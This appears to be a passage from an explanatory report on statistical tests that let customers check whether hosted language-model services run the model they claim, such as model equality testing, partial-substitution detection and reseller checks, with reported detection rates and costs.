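If users could detect a change themselves, they would not have to wait for the company to explain it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model.

One answer proves little because language models choose their words partly at random. The tester therefore sends each of 20 to 25 prompts about ten times to both the service and a reference copy of the model. In one version of the test, the model had to continue fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages.

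The test then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, character by character, and counts the positions where they match. In simplified form, the statistic is:

D = A + B − 2C

A is the average number of matches between two reference answers, B is the average between two of the service's answers, and C is the average between one answer from each side. D, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is A + B − 2C. If both sides run the same model, all three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. If A is 30, B is 34 and C is 27, then D is 30 + 34 − (2 × 27) = 10, because answers from the same side resemble each other more than answers from different sides.

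To check whether a D of 10 is unusually large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sides many times, recalculating D each time. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles produce a D of 10 or more, the tester concludes that the service differs from the reference.

In simulations with a 5% limit on false alarms, the test typically detected compression or watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written) 77.4% of the time. It was much weaker at detecting weights stored at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision, a mild and widely accepted form of compression. It detected further training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the model was trained on computer code and tested on Wikipedia text. It detected every replacement of the model with one from another family.

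In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit precision as faithful. Eleven services, or 35%, still differed from Meta's weights: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. With false alarms limited to 1%, fewer than one of the 31 services would be expected to fail by chance.

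A failure shows that customers were not getting quite what the name implied, but it does not show that the company deceived anyone. The company might have compressed the weights, added a watermark or misconfigured a setting. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any technique that could alter the answers. Some of the differences were large. One of Perplexity's services differed from Meta's Llama 3 8B about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

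A different answer may be just as good. On a set of programming problems, larger values of D were only moderately associated with larger differences in accuracy.

Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the companies whose services passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclosed this. They also published their code and a million model answers, so others can repeat the work. No test in the survey cost more than a dollar.

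### Honest variation and partial substitution

An honest company can run the same model with different chips, software and settings, each of which slightly changes the answers. A test for substituted models that is too sensitive will wrongly flag honest companies, while a less sensitive one may miss a company that uses a cheaper model for only some requests. Customers cannot detect such a substitution from a single answer.

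*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for such partial substitution. The test scores how likely the claimed model would be to write each answer at several settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. An honest company's settings may shift the scores, but an answer from another model tends to look unusual at every temperature.

The test needs 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents. On 26 honest services offering open models from Alibaba or Google, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

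This test would still have been too weak to detect the early stage of Anthropic's misrouting, which affected 0.8% of requests. A sample of 200 would have contained one or two affected answers on average, compared with 20 in the 10% case. The test would probably have missed them even if they had looked as strange as another model's answers. At the 16% peak, the sample would have contained about 32 affected answers, but by then users had been complaining for weeks.

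*DiFR* (2025) summarises another test, which needs only one answer per prompt from the service but typically 100 from a reference copy of the model. The tester ranks the service's answer among the reference answers by the probability that the reference model assigns to each. If both sides run the same model, the ranks should be evenly distributed across many prompts. This keeps the number of paid requests low, but the tester has to run the reference model.

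### Closed models

The main obstacle to testing closed models such as GPT-6, Claude and Gemini is that outsiders do not have reference weights. Without these weights, they cannot calculate how likely the genuine model is to give a particular answer, or generate new answers from a copy known to be genuine.

A customer can use the service's own earlier answers as the reference, as Gao and colleagues suggest. Suppose that in February the housing office sends Sortwell 25 invented letters ten times each and saves the answers. If it repeats this every month, it might detect the new weights in March and the compressed copy in June, but it could detect September's instruction only if some of the letters mentioned damp. The results would give an approximate date for each detected change, but not its cause, and would not show whether the February model was the one Brightmoor had advertised. The office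 has to start saving answers before the change, which few customers will think to do.

Closed models sold through resellers can be checked against the developer's own API. Resellers have a motive to cheat because they can charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. The test measures agreement with the official model rather than correctness, so a mistake that the official model makes consistently is also useful evidence.

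In an experiment with 16 services, the test detected all 155 substitutions and rejected none of the 16 genuine ones. Sixteen is a small sample for judging false alarms, since a test that wrongly rejected one honest reseller in ten would still have about a 19% chance of making no mistakes in 16 attempts. Checking a reseller of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs about 67 cents, which is reasonable. But the test cannot show whether the official service matches its description, because it uses that service as the standard.

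The tools an agent chooses can also be evidence of which model it runs on. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a test that gives a model a task and a set of tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, and records how often it chooses each one. These choices distinguished the models in all 630 pairs tested. The researchers developed the method because they think written answers are becoming less reliable for identifying the models behind agents, but it still needs a trusted reference for comparison.

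Providers are removing some of the controls and data that outside testers rely on. GPT-6 Astra does not let customers set the temperature or see the probabilities of the words it chooses, and Google began phasing out the temperature setting in July 2026. Testers can still compare answers at the default setting, but a change to that default may look like a new model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many other methods need internal data from the model or an honest report from the provider. It proposes checking the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services already show users.

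Cryptographic proofs could in principle show exactly which model produced an answer, without statistics. The provider would have to generate a proof for every answer, and in a 2022 experiment, proving a single prediction by a small image-recognition model took 41 minutes. Attestation is far more practical for large models, but it also requires the provider's cooperation.
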